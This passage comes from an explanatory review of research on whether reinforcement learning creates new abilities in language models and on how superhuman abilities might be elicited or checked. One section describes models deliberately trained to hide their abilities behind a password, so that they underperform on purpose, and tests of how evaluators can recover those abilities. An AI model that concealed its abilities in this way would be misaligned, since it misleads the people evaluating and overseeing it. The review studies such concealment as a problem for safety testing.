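Most of this dispute concerns models whose pretraining data only the developer can inspect. Zhang and colleagues avoided this limitation by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on computer-generated word problems. They built each problem from a graph that shows which quantities depend on which others, then turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In a simple problem, a zoo might have two elephants and three times as many owls, and the model must find the total. This takes one multiplication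 and one addition, and harder problems take more operations.

Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model could then solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

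The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of operations: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On problems with up to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any that model had seen in either stage of training. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 per cent. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond what the model could do. Zhang and colleagues call the range between these extremes the model's "edge of competence".

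They argue that this reconciles the two sides. Yang Yue and colleagues tested models on standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well, while the studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. This is plausible, especially given how many duplicates of test problems Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. But pass@128 was already close to its maximum on easy problems, which partly explains why it didn't improve there.

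### How much exposure was enough

A second experiment tested whether reinforcement learning could carry a skill into a setting that pretraining had barely covered. During pretraining, the model saw problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that came from the second setting, then gave every version of the model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half of them in the second setting.

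Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the rare setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60 per cent. During pretraining, the model had learned the rare setting only from simple problems, and had learned to do long calculations in the other setting. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine the two.

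One per cent is still a lot of data. If the share is measured in tokens, it is 100 million tokens of very simple problems, and even the unsuccessful version had 10 million, enough to fill about a hundred books. The experiment doesn't show whether the training data must contain a certain share or a certain amount of such problems. A subject that makes up one millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus also has 10 million tokens, and nobody has tested whether that would be enough for a much larger model.

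On harder problems, the model's correct solutions in the rare setting often had a different structure from those it had seen in the common setting. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model was creating new patterns of reasoning as well as copying old ones. But long solutions can differ in more ways, so some of this difference in structure would occur anyway.

They also tested mid-training, which continues ordinary next-token training on a narrower set of data before reinforcement learning starts. With the same amount of compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Mid-training is useful when developers have solutions slightly beyond the model's level, but they would have few of these once the model reached the limit of human ability.

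### Practising parts and practising wholes

If reinforcement learning mainly helps models combine what they know, it matters whether they can practise the parts separately. Kong and colleagues tested this with 24 functions that each change a string of characters. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions that applied three functions in a row, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string. Accuracy rose from 83 to 98 per cent on three-function combinations the model had trained on, and from 22 to 55 per cent on new ones.

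Practising single functions helped much less than practising combinations. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, the researchers compared the two on new combinations of four functions:

| Training | Accuracy on new four-function combinations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on three-function combinations | 42.6% |

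Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on single attempts by about 40 percentage points, averaged over several lengths of combination. If the fine-tuned model had a 4.8 per cent chance on every problem, it would solve over 99 per cent of them within 128 attempts. It more likely had some chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, but the averages are not enough to establish this. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes the model much more reliable at new combinations, but weaker evidence that the model could not do them before.

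The worked solutions also mattered. When Kong and colleagues left four of the functions out of these solutions, accuracy on new three-function combinations rose only from 15 to 36 per cent, even though reinforcement learning still used every function. They argue that the model learns the parts from worked solutions, which always arrange them in the same familiar ways, and learns which parts it can use elsewhere from its varied attempts during reinforcement learning.

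In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked more closely at what the base model could already do, using the number game Countdown, in which players must reach a target using each of the given numbers once. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters solved 68 to 75 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 per cent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

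In another test, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or its extensions to four numbers from the training data. The base model could write expressions of this form, but it very rarely used them for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the number of attempts allowed in training. It learned to do so after reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles. (Some Countdown puzzles have several solutions, so the model may occasionally have earned a reward with the removed pattern.) The model therefore gained a largely new ability to recognise when to use an expression it could already write. Models lacked that kind of recognition in many of the earlier experiments on combining facts.

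Some patterns remained difficult. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a player can calculate 8 / (3 − 8/3). A model writing this from left to right has to start the division before it has written the complicated divisor that makes it work. The smallest model's answers of this form were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for divisions with two numbers on each side.

### When a needed skill is missing

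Combining skills is harder still when one of them is new. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, which programs use to store information. They trained one group of models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on whole sequences of insertions and deletions.

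Models that had practised single operations improved at those but did little better on sequences, while models that had practised sequences improved at both. One reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time gets all 30 steps of a sequence right only 55 per cent of the time. Another is that long sequences lead to intermediate states that rarely occur in single-step practice.

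The researchers then tested whether this training helped with tasks that needed a skill the model had not practised. For example, a model that had learned to build search trees from single numbers had to build them from two-dimensional points, which requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. The gains were small, while training directly on the new task produced much larger ones. Gains were also modest when the researchers described familiar tasks as stories about clinic appointments or travel between planets.

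So the model was large enough to learn the new task, but learning to combine certain operations had done little to teach it a missing one. However, the training lasted only 30 steps, so the result is little evidence of what would happen over the months of training that leading developers can afford.

### Three starting points

These results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring two things for each task. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest feasible number of attempts. The other is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when told which step to take, with the least reliable step setting the score. Together they give three regimes:

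- *Amplification*: the model knows the steps and sometimes solves the whole task. Reinforcement learning makes its successes more frequent, mostly raising pass@1.
- *Composition-limited*: the model knows the steps but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if it finds a few successes to reward.
- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks at least one step and rarely or never solves the task. It probably needs other training first.

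Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models first learned one or both operations, and some then studied worked examples that combined them. All of them then had the same reinforcement learning on combinations of two to four operations. The table gives pass@64 on new combinations before and after it:

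| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

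Two of the three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. The third model, Gemma, had also failed on all the test problems, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those successes were enough for it to start learning, though they amount to only about one in 21,000 attempts if it solved each problem once.

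Whether a model ever succeeds clearly matters in these results. The evidence for the second measure is weaker, and Qu acknowledges not having shown that it improves predictions. Models that learned G only from combined examples scored almost zero on applying G by itself, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions, so testing steps separately can miss a skill a model has. Still, 100 combined examples helped the models that already knew both operations but not those that knew only F, so knowing the parts made the examples more useful.

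### What a model can practically reach

Qu's regimes describe degrees, but many arguments about reinforcement learning depend on a yes-or-no answer. Li and Liu (2026) propose a dividing line in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a practical budget its "accessible support". Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

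They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its base model. The best possible result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. A correct answer that had a probability of 1 per cent rises to 99.6 per cent. One that had a probability of one in a billion rises to only 0.002 per cent. (Even this assumes that training comes across the rare answer, which it probably wouldn't.)

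Li and Liu count a behaviour as accessible if it is common, or if it is rare but turns up in repeated sampling. Behaviours that need a long series of unlikely intermediate steps fall outside this category. Making them accessible usually requires changing how the model produces its attempts, for example by adding a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information. Fine-tuning on solutions found by a search program can create an ability, while reinforcement learning may only make an existing one more reliable, so the type of training alone doesn't show whether an ability is new.

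The paper has no experiments and gives no rule for choosing the budget of attempts. An answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt is very unlikely to appear in ten attempts but almost certain to appear in 10,000. The same training would therefore count as creation under the smaller budget and elicitation under the larger one. This is inconvenient, but it makes disputes easier to settle, since anyone who claims that an ability is new has to state the number of attempts.

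Drawing out existing abilities at single steps can also add the ability to complete whole solutions. Suppose a proof takes 300 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 53 trillion, so no feasible number of attempts would be likely to succeed. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9 per cent, the chance becomes 74 per cent. For superhuman performance, this gain in reliability may matter more than whether any single step is new.

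### Whether the results count as interpolation

None of these experiments produced superhuman results, because a patient person could solve the zoo problems or rotate the digits. But the experiments indicate how to classify a superhuman result produced the same way, such as a long proof that no mathematician had found.

The proof would almost certainly count as extrapolation in the geometric sense, but so does nearly everything else a model handles, so this gives no evidence about what reinforcement learning added.

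If interpolation means staying within the support of the training data, whether a model is interpolating depends on the problem it is given and on which data are counted. When Zhang and colleagues used only problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning, problems with 15 to 20 were outside the support of both training stages. But if a developer trains a model on thousands of competition problems, a new problem of the same kind is within the support, so the model's solution can count as interpolation even if it is better than any person's.

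Recombination fits the evidence best. The successful models combined operations, settings or patterns they had already seen, and they did badly when a necessary part was missing or too rare. A superhuman proof built from known steps would also be recombination, and so would count as interpolation in the broad sense. But human text would not determine which of the many possible combinations was correct. The model would find it by trying combinations, and a program would confirm it. The corpus of text by lawyers and cryptographers lacked this search and checking, which a model would need to find a new attack on a cipher.

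Such a model combines steps from human writing, but it learned much of how to combine them from the checker's verdicts. Saying that it "only interpolates" is therefore accurate about the steps but misleading about where its skill came from. Learning from verdicts has no obvious limit at the human level, but it is possible only for tasks that a program can check.

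## Drawing out abilities that people cannot demonstrate or grade

For most work, no program can check the answer, so developers rely on people to write examples or grade the model's attempts. This becomes a problem once a model can do better than those people. Suppose a model could judge business plans better than any investor. Examples written by investors would teach it to answer like an investor, and investors grading its attempts would mark down good judgements whose reasons they did not see.

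A tester would then see a model that is about as good as an investor, and could easily conclude that it could do no better. On an ordinary task, the tester could try better examples and see whether the score went up, but here nobody has better examples, and perhaps nobody can tell whether the answers have improved. Researchers therefore study elicitation on tasks where they know the right answers and can withhold them from the method they are testing.

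### Abilities hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models and then measured how much ability they could recover. In one case, they fine-tuned a coding model with 7 billion parameters to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor programs of a much smaller model when it didn't. They did the same with competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and explanations of mistakes in code. The model's score with the password shows how much hidden ability there is to recover.

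The only prompts that raised the scores contained something very close to the password. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help. Someone who tested the coding model only with prompts would have concluded that it was a poor programmer.

The results of fine-tuning depended on what the tester could supply:

| What the tester has | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Nearly all of the hidden performance on three of the four tasks |
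| Demonstrations by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own performance, but often far less than the hidden performance |
| Correct grades, for a model that sometimes succeeds | Most of the hidden performance on writing and criticising code |
| Correct grades, for a model that almost never succeeds | Little or nothing |

When the answers were long, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a model learns much less from the letter of the right option than from a whole program.

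Good demonstrations in one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. The same happened, to varying degrees, across the subjects of the multiple-choice test, even when each subject had its own password. If naturally hidden abilities behaved like this, people could give demonstrations in subjects they know well and unlock a model's abilities in subjects they don't. However, these models had probably learned something like a switch that makes every answer poor unless the password appears, and a few good examples may be enough to turn it off. There is no reason to expect a single switch to control abilities that a model learned during pretraining and that nothing has prompted it to display.

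Criticising code was the exception among the four tasks. Even good reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the hidden ability came from reinforcement learning and the references did not resemble what the model would write. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered nearly all of the ability when they fine-tuned on explanations in the model's own style, but nobody could write such examples for an ability that only the model has.

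Training with grades failed when the model produced too few good answers to reward, which also causes many failures of reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly ever reached the right answer.

On a superhuman task, people can supply only weaker demonstrations and doubtful grades. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable in this situation. They also expect natural cases to be harder than theirs, because they deliberately trained the good behaviour into their models, which may have made it easy to bring back. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that acquired it later.

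### A weak teacher and a stronger student

The best-known study of weak supervision is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. The researchers used a small model in place of the human expert and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it often got wrong. They then fine-tuned the large model on those labels. To set a ceiling for comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers.

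Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap, and one that only matches the teacher has recovered none.

In nearly every setting the student beat its teacher, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
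|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as questions of common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

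The chess models of Zhang and colleagues outplayed the people whose games they learned from because the random errors of many players cancelled out. Here a single teacher makes systematic errors, failing on the questions that a small model finds hard. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data would copy all of those errors and do no better than the teacher. Their student did better because its training was short and it had already learned a great deal about the tasks. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

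Longer training could undo the gain. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task.

The reward for confidence lets the student keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, which presumably had less knowledge of their own to use.

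Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too optimistic, one of which they call pretraining leakage. The large model's pretraining data included examples of people doing many of these tasks, or similar ones, at a good human level. For example, it very probably contained school science questions similar to those in one of the tests. The weak labels therefore only had to draw out abilities that were already demonstrated in the data. Superhuman work would not appear there in the same way, so superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out.

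They also worry that future models will be very good at predicting what people say. Such a model, if trained on human labels, might learn to answer as the labeller would, including the errors. The student models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models, so they may have been less likely to copy their teachers' mistakes.

To test whether leakage fully explained their results, Burns and colleagues also tried a network that had learned from pictures without labels. They fine-tuned it on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and it became much more accurate than AlexNet. So weak labels can draw out knowledge that nobody demonstrated in the training data. But pictures probably fall into groups that a network can find without labels, and a superhuman judgement about a business plan may not stand out as clearly.

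### Limiting what the student copies

Later work has tried to stop the strong model from learning the weak model's errors. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for doing so. In its analysis, the strong model's performance approaches the weak model's unless something constrains the training. Imitation would then limit the strong model even though it starts out knowing more than the model it imitates.

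One simple constraint is to leave out the weak labels that are likely to do harm when training the strong model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) did this and outperformed methods that use every label. With several weak teachers, the student can also learn which ones to follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that weak models differ more in quality on unfamiliar kinds of data, so its method adjusts each teacher's weight while the student trains. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without being told which one that was. As with the annotators in the experiments by Ghiasvand and colleagues, the likely explanation is that the best teacher agreed most often with what the student already knew.

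Another approach is to refine the weak answers before training on them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) compares current refinement methods with an idealised procedure and concludes that they fall short of it, though the idealised procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model writes several answers and the weak model supervises by commenting on each one. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or pick the best answer. A frozen copy of the strong model then reads the comments, and the strong model learns to answer as that copy does, but without seeing any comments. This could suit tasks where people notice faults more easily than they avoid them. For example, a client may spot that a contract says nothing about late payment without being able to draft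 a good contract. The method is less useful when the client can't see the fault either.

### Labels that make sense together

If weak labels mislead a model, a more radical option is to use no external labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that matched training on correct labels in truthfulness and school mathematics. In ICM, a base model labels its own training data, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those labels.

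Suppose the data are mathematical problems with proposed solutions, and each solution needs the label "True" or "False". ICM looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. For each label, it shows the model all the other labelled examples and measures the probability the model gives to that label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability. If the labels follow a concept the model has, such as mathematical correctness, the model can predict each label from the rest, and the sum is higher. Four labels with a probability of 0.9 each give a sum of −0.42, while four that the model can only guess, with a probability of 0.5 each, give −2.77.

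However, labelling everything "True" also makes every label easy to predict. If each then had a probability of 0.95, the sum would be −0.21, which beats the sensible labels. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for logical contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

Two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The researchers normally start with α at 50, so in small cases the penalty may not be enough. If the four examples are two pairs of rival answers, labelling all of them "True" scores about −14, counting each contradiction in both directions, and the sensible labels score about −21. The search therefore has to remove contradictions directly as well as penalising them:

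1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, usually reject the change, and do so more often when the fall is large or the search is far along.

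Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The method needed two to four rounds per example on average. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately, because the search can correct them later.

ICM uses no outside labels, but it depends on the wording of the question. Swapping all the "True" and "False" labels in a set of comparisons creates no contradictions. The model avoids the swapped version because it assigns a low probability to "True" as the label for "lying is more harmless than honesty".

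The researchers compared models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on other labels:

| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

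The supplied labels are the correct answers, except in the choice of replies, where each label is one person's opinion and the right answer is the majority view of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority view better than training on single opinions did, which is useful but does not surpass human judgement.

ICM's labels also worked better than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

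They then used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model trained to judge answers gave the scores, so they measure agreement with that model. But when Claude 4 Sonnet judges were trained on 5,000 comparisons each, the one trained on human labels was better on average than the one trained on ICM's. On two difficult tests where most of the judges were close to guessing, the judge trained on human labels was right 66 per cent of the time.

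### Guessing an author's gender

Only the blog-post task tested an ability that the researchers considered strongly superhuman. The model was given one post by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose the one that a man was more likely to have written. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the right answers were known. Five people labelled 100 of the test pairs and were right 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached almost 80 per cent, about the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting the model with human labels did much worse.

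With only 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about 10 points in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20. The choice of people is a more serious problem. They were native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, hired through a freelancing site, not specialists in identifying authors. Specialists who had practised on similar posts and checked their answers might have done considerably better. The result shows that a model beat capable readers, but not whether it would beat the best individual expert.

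The model could have learned this ability from the many web pages where the author's gender is easy to work out from a name, a profile or a remark about a husband or wife. It can predict the rest of such a page better if it learns which writing habits are more common among men and which among women. These pages don't show people guessing an author's gender, but they contain both the writing and the answer, much as AlphaFold's training data contained both the protein and its measured shape.

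This makes the result a good example of how a model can surpass ordinary readers by interpolation. The pattern is spread over far more pages than anyone could read, and the facts there are mostly correct because people know their own gender. We learn less from the result about tasks where the text rarely records the right answer. For example, a business plan seldom appears next to an account of how the business would have done under a different plan.

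The Llama models' pretraining data may even have included the blogs used to test them, since the collection dates from 2006 and other researchers have used it widely. The paper gives several reasons to worry less about contamination. For example, Llama base models scored close to guessing on the other three tasks when given only a prompt, and the researchers had changed the format of the mathematics and truthfulness questions. But a prompt that fails to bring out an ability could just as easily fail to bring out memorized answers. The strongest reason, that the data for the Claude assistant was not in Claude's pretraining corpus, does not apply to the blogs.

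### When the model settles on the wrong idea

The researchers also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. The instructions were only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model could not have inferred this preference from the poems or the instructions. A few labelled examples would probably have conveyed it.

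So ICM can find an idea only if the model already has it and the task prompts the model to use it. Complete failure on an arbitrary preference is at least easy to notice when someone has the answers. It would be worse if ICM found an idea other than the intended one and consistently used it to label everything.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less computing, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. An earlier comparison had found the two methods about equally accurate. They also tested probes, which are simple formulas that read an answer from the numbers inside a network. They trained some probes without labels, by searching for a pattern that gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial.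 For others they used easy-to-hard generalisation, training on easy items that people can label and testing on hard ones that they can't. The easy items asked which of two numbers was larger.

In one test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematical problem. Adding a statement to the prompt that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to have made more errors when the distraction was more noticeable to the model.

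Sometimes the labels followed the distraction instead of the intended idea. Canavan and colleagues gave the models political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Without known answers to check them against, the labels might have looked coherent.

Real data can also be lopsided. A company searching for sabotage would have thousands of harmless computer commands and perhaps no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of commands that were 99 or 100 per cent safe, then measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on comparing numbers, which never used the lopsided data, reached 0.87 with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.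 No other method exceeded 0.75.

Canavan and colleagues' last test mixed school mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give confident scores on the mathematics and uncertain scores on the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics, where 50 per cent would mean that the scores were about equally confident on both. No method reached 60 per cent, although some separated right from wrong solutions well. On a research question beyond the model's ability, such a method could return a confident answer that means nothing.

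Pooling several probes, or combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. The study did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might work better. But the researchers helped the unsupervised probes by using correct answers, which would be unavailable on a superhuman task, to choose which layer of the network to read and which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

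Canavan and colleagues point out that these methods are most useful when nobody has the answers, which is also when their failures would go unnoticed. A high score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a task beyond human ability.

### From easy questions to hard ones

If people can label only the easier questions, it matters how far training on those carries over to harder ones. Earlier studies disagree. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions helped with hard ones almost as much as training on hard ones did. Sun and colleagues found that year that models trained to solve easy problems might not solve hard ones, but that models trained to judge solutions to easy problems could judge solutions to hard ones. If the result about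 judging holds widely, a model trained to judge easy cases could supply the grades that reinforcement learning needs for hard problems.

Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from using people's ideas of difficulty. They instead took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

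The fit gives every model an ability score and every question a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher answers it correctly 73 per cent of the time. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

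Training helped most with questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly on questions from the middle of the range onwards. On some benchmarks, training at one end of the range left the model worse at the other end than it had been without any training. In school mathematics, Qwen models carried over a moderate amount of what they learned to questions of other difficulties, while Llama models mostly did not.

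The benchmark of reasoning about short stories has 756 questions, or about 76 per group, so single results on it are unreliable. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 per group and shows the same decline. More importantly, the study used only fine-tuning on supplied answers, starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions. A narrow set of extra examples may disrupt such a model more than it teaches it. Reinforcement learning carried over better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on artificial word problems, though only to problems slightly harder than those the model had practised.

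The study also found that people's ideas of difficulty matched the models' poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in school mathematics but −0.08 in competition mathematics. School grade was also a poor guide, as it was for LittleLearner.

This could explain some of the earlier optimism. A set of questions that people find easy will include some that models find hard, so training on it may cover much of the models' range. People who label only the questions they can answer might benefit from the same mismatch. But people know the answer to every question in these benchmarks, so results on even the hardest group give little evidence of how far human labels would generalize to questions that no person can answer.

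### Designing a more convincing test

A convincing test of superhuman elicitation needs correct answers to check the results against, but those answers must play no part in the method. This is hard to ensure because researchers can let the answers influence their choices without training on them. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. The ICM researchers were suspicious of their own results, so they copied the data to a file without labels and reran the method. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

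The human comparison also has to be strong. It should include specialists who have time, an incentive to do well and practice with known answers, and perhaps a group of them working together. A simple statistical program trained on labelled cases would be a useful second comparison. If this program matches the language model, the model may have outperformed the specialists because they were poor at the task, rather than because it has unusual insight.

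Finally, someone has to check what the training data could have contained. If the data is secret, the safest test question is one whose answer did not exist when training ended.

Clinical trials could meet all three conditions. Researchers could collect pairs of trials that hospitals registered before a model's training ended but reported only afterwards. They could then ask which treatment in each pair was more likely to work. ICM would label older pairs without seeing their results, and experienced trial designers would make forecasts for the new ones. The researchers should also check whether the model was favouring large companies or famous universities, which might be easier for it to detect than the quality of the treatment.

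They could then fine-tune a second copy of the model on the known results of the older trials. If that copy did much better on the new pairs than the one trained with ICM, the model could learn to make the forecasts but ICM had failed to elicit that ability. If neither copy did better than the trial designers, it would be more likely that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that no one could predict the results much better from the trials' descriptions.

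## Tasks on which current systems outperform people

Language models beat people at some tasks, including guessing the next word of a web page and settling questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Interpolation is one possible explanation, but reinforcement learning, tools, long searches and repeated attempts may all contribute. The people in these comparisons range from volunteers to generations of specialists.

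### Guessing the next token

The oldest clear case is next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play an online game. Players read the start of a passage from the web and guessed what followed one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29 per cent. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player.

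Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the gap between people and models may come from tokens that are word fragments. The gap was much smaller on whole-word tokens, but limiting the comparison to these also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second experiment they compared two candidates at a time. Suppose the next word is "tea", and a player thinks "coffee" is twice as likely and "milk" half as likely. If these were the only possible words, the player's probability for "tea" would be 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated such sums from a sample of likely tokens, and people again did worse than small models. The method tends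 to overstate any predictor's performance, so this bias probably did not cause the result. The method also assumes that players choose their probabilities rationally, which the researchers call questionable.

These models used no search, tools or reinforcement learning. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for their accuracy, because the smaller models did about as well on passages they had not trained on as on passages they had. This is the clearest evidence that learning to imitate human text can produce a superhuman skill. Pooling people's guesses might not do much to help them match the models. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 50 people together predicted 28 per cent of the words in a podcast, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-2.

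The training data suits next-token prediction unusually well because it gives the right answer after every prompt, even though it doesn't show anyone predicting text. People have little reason to practise guessing tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a model could outperform people at this task and still be bad at planning.

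### Predicting the results of experiments

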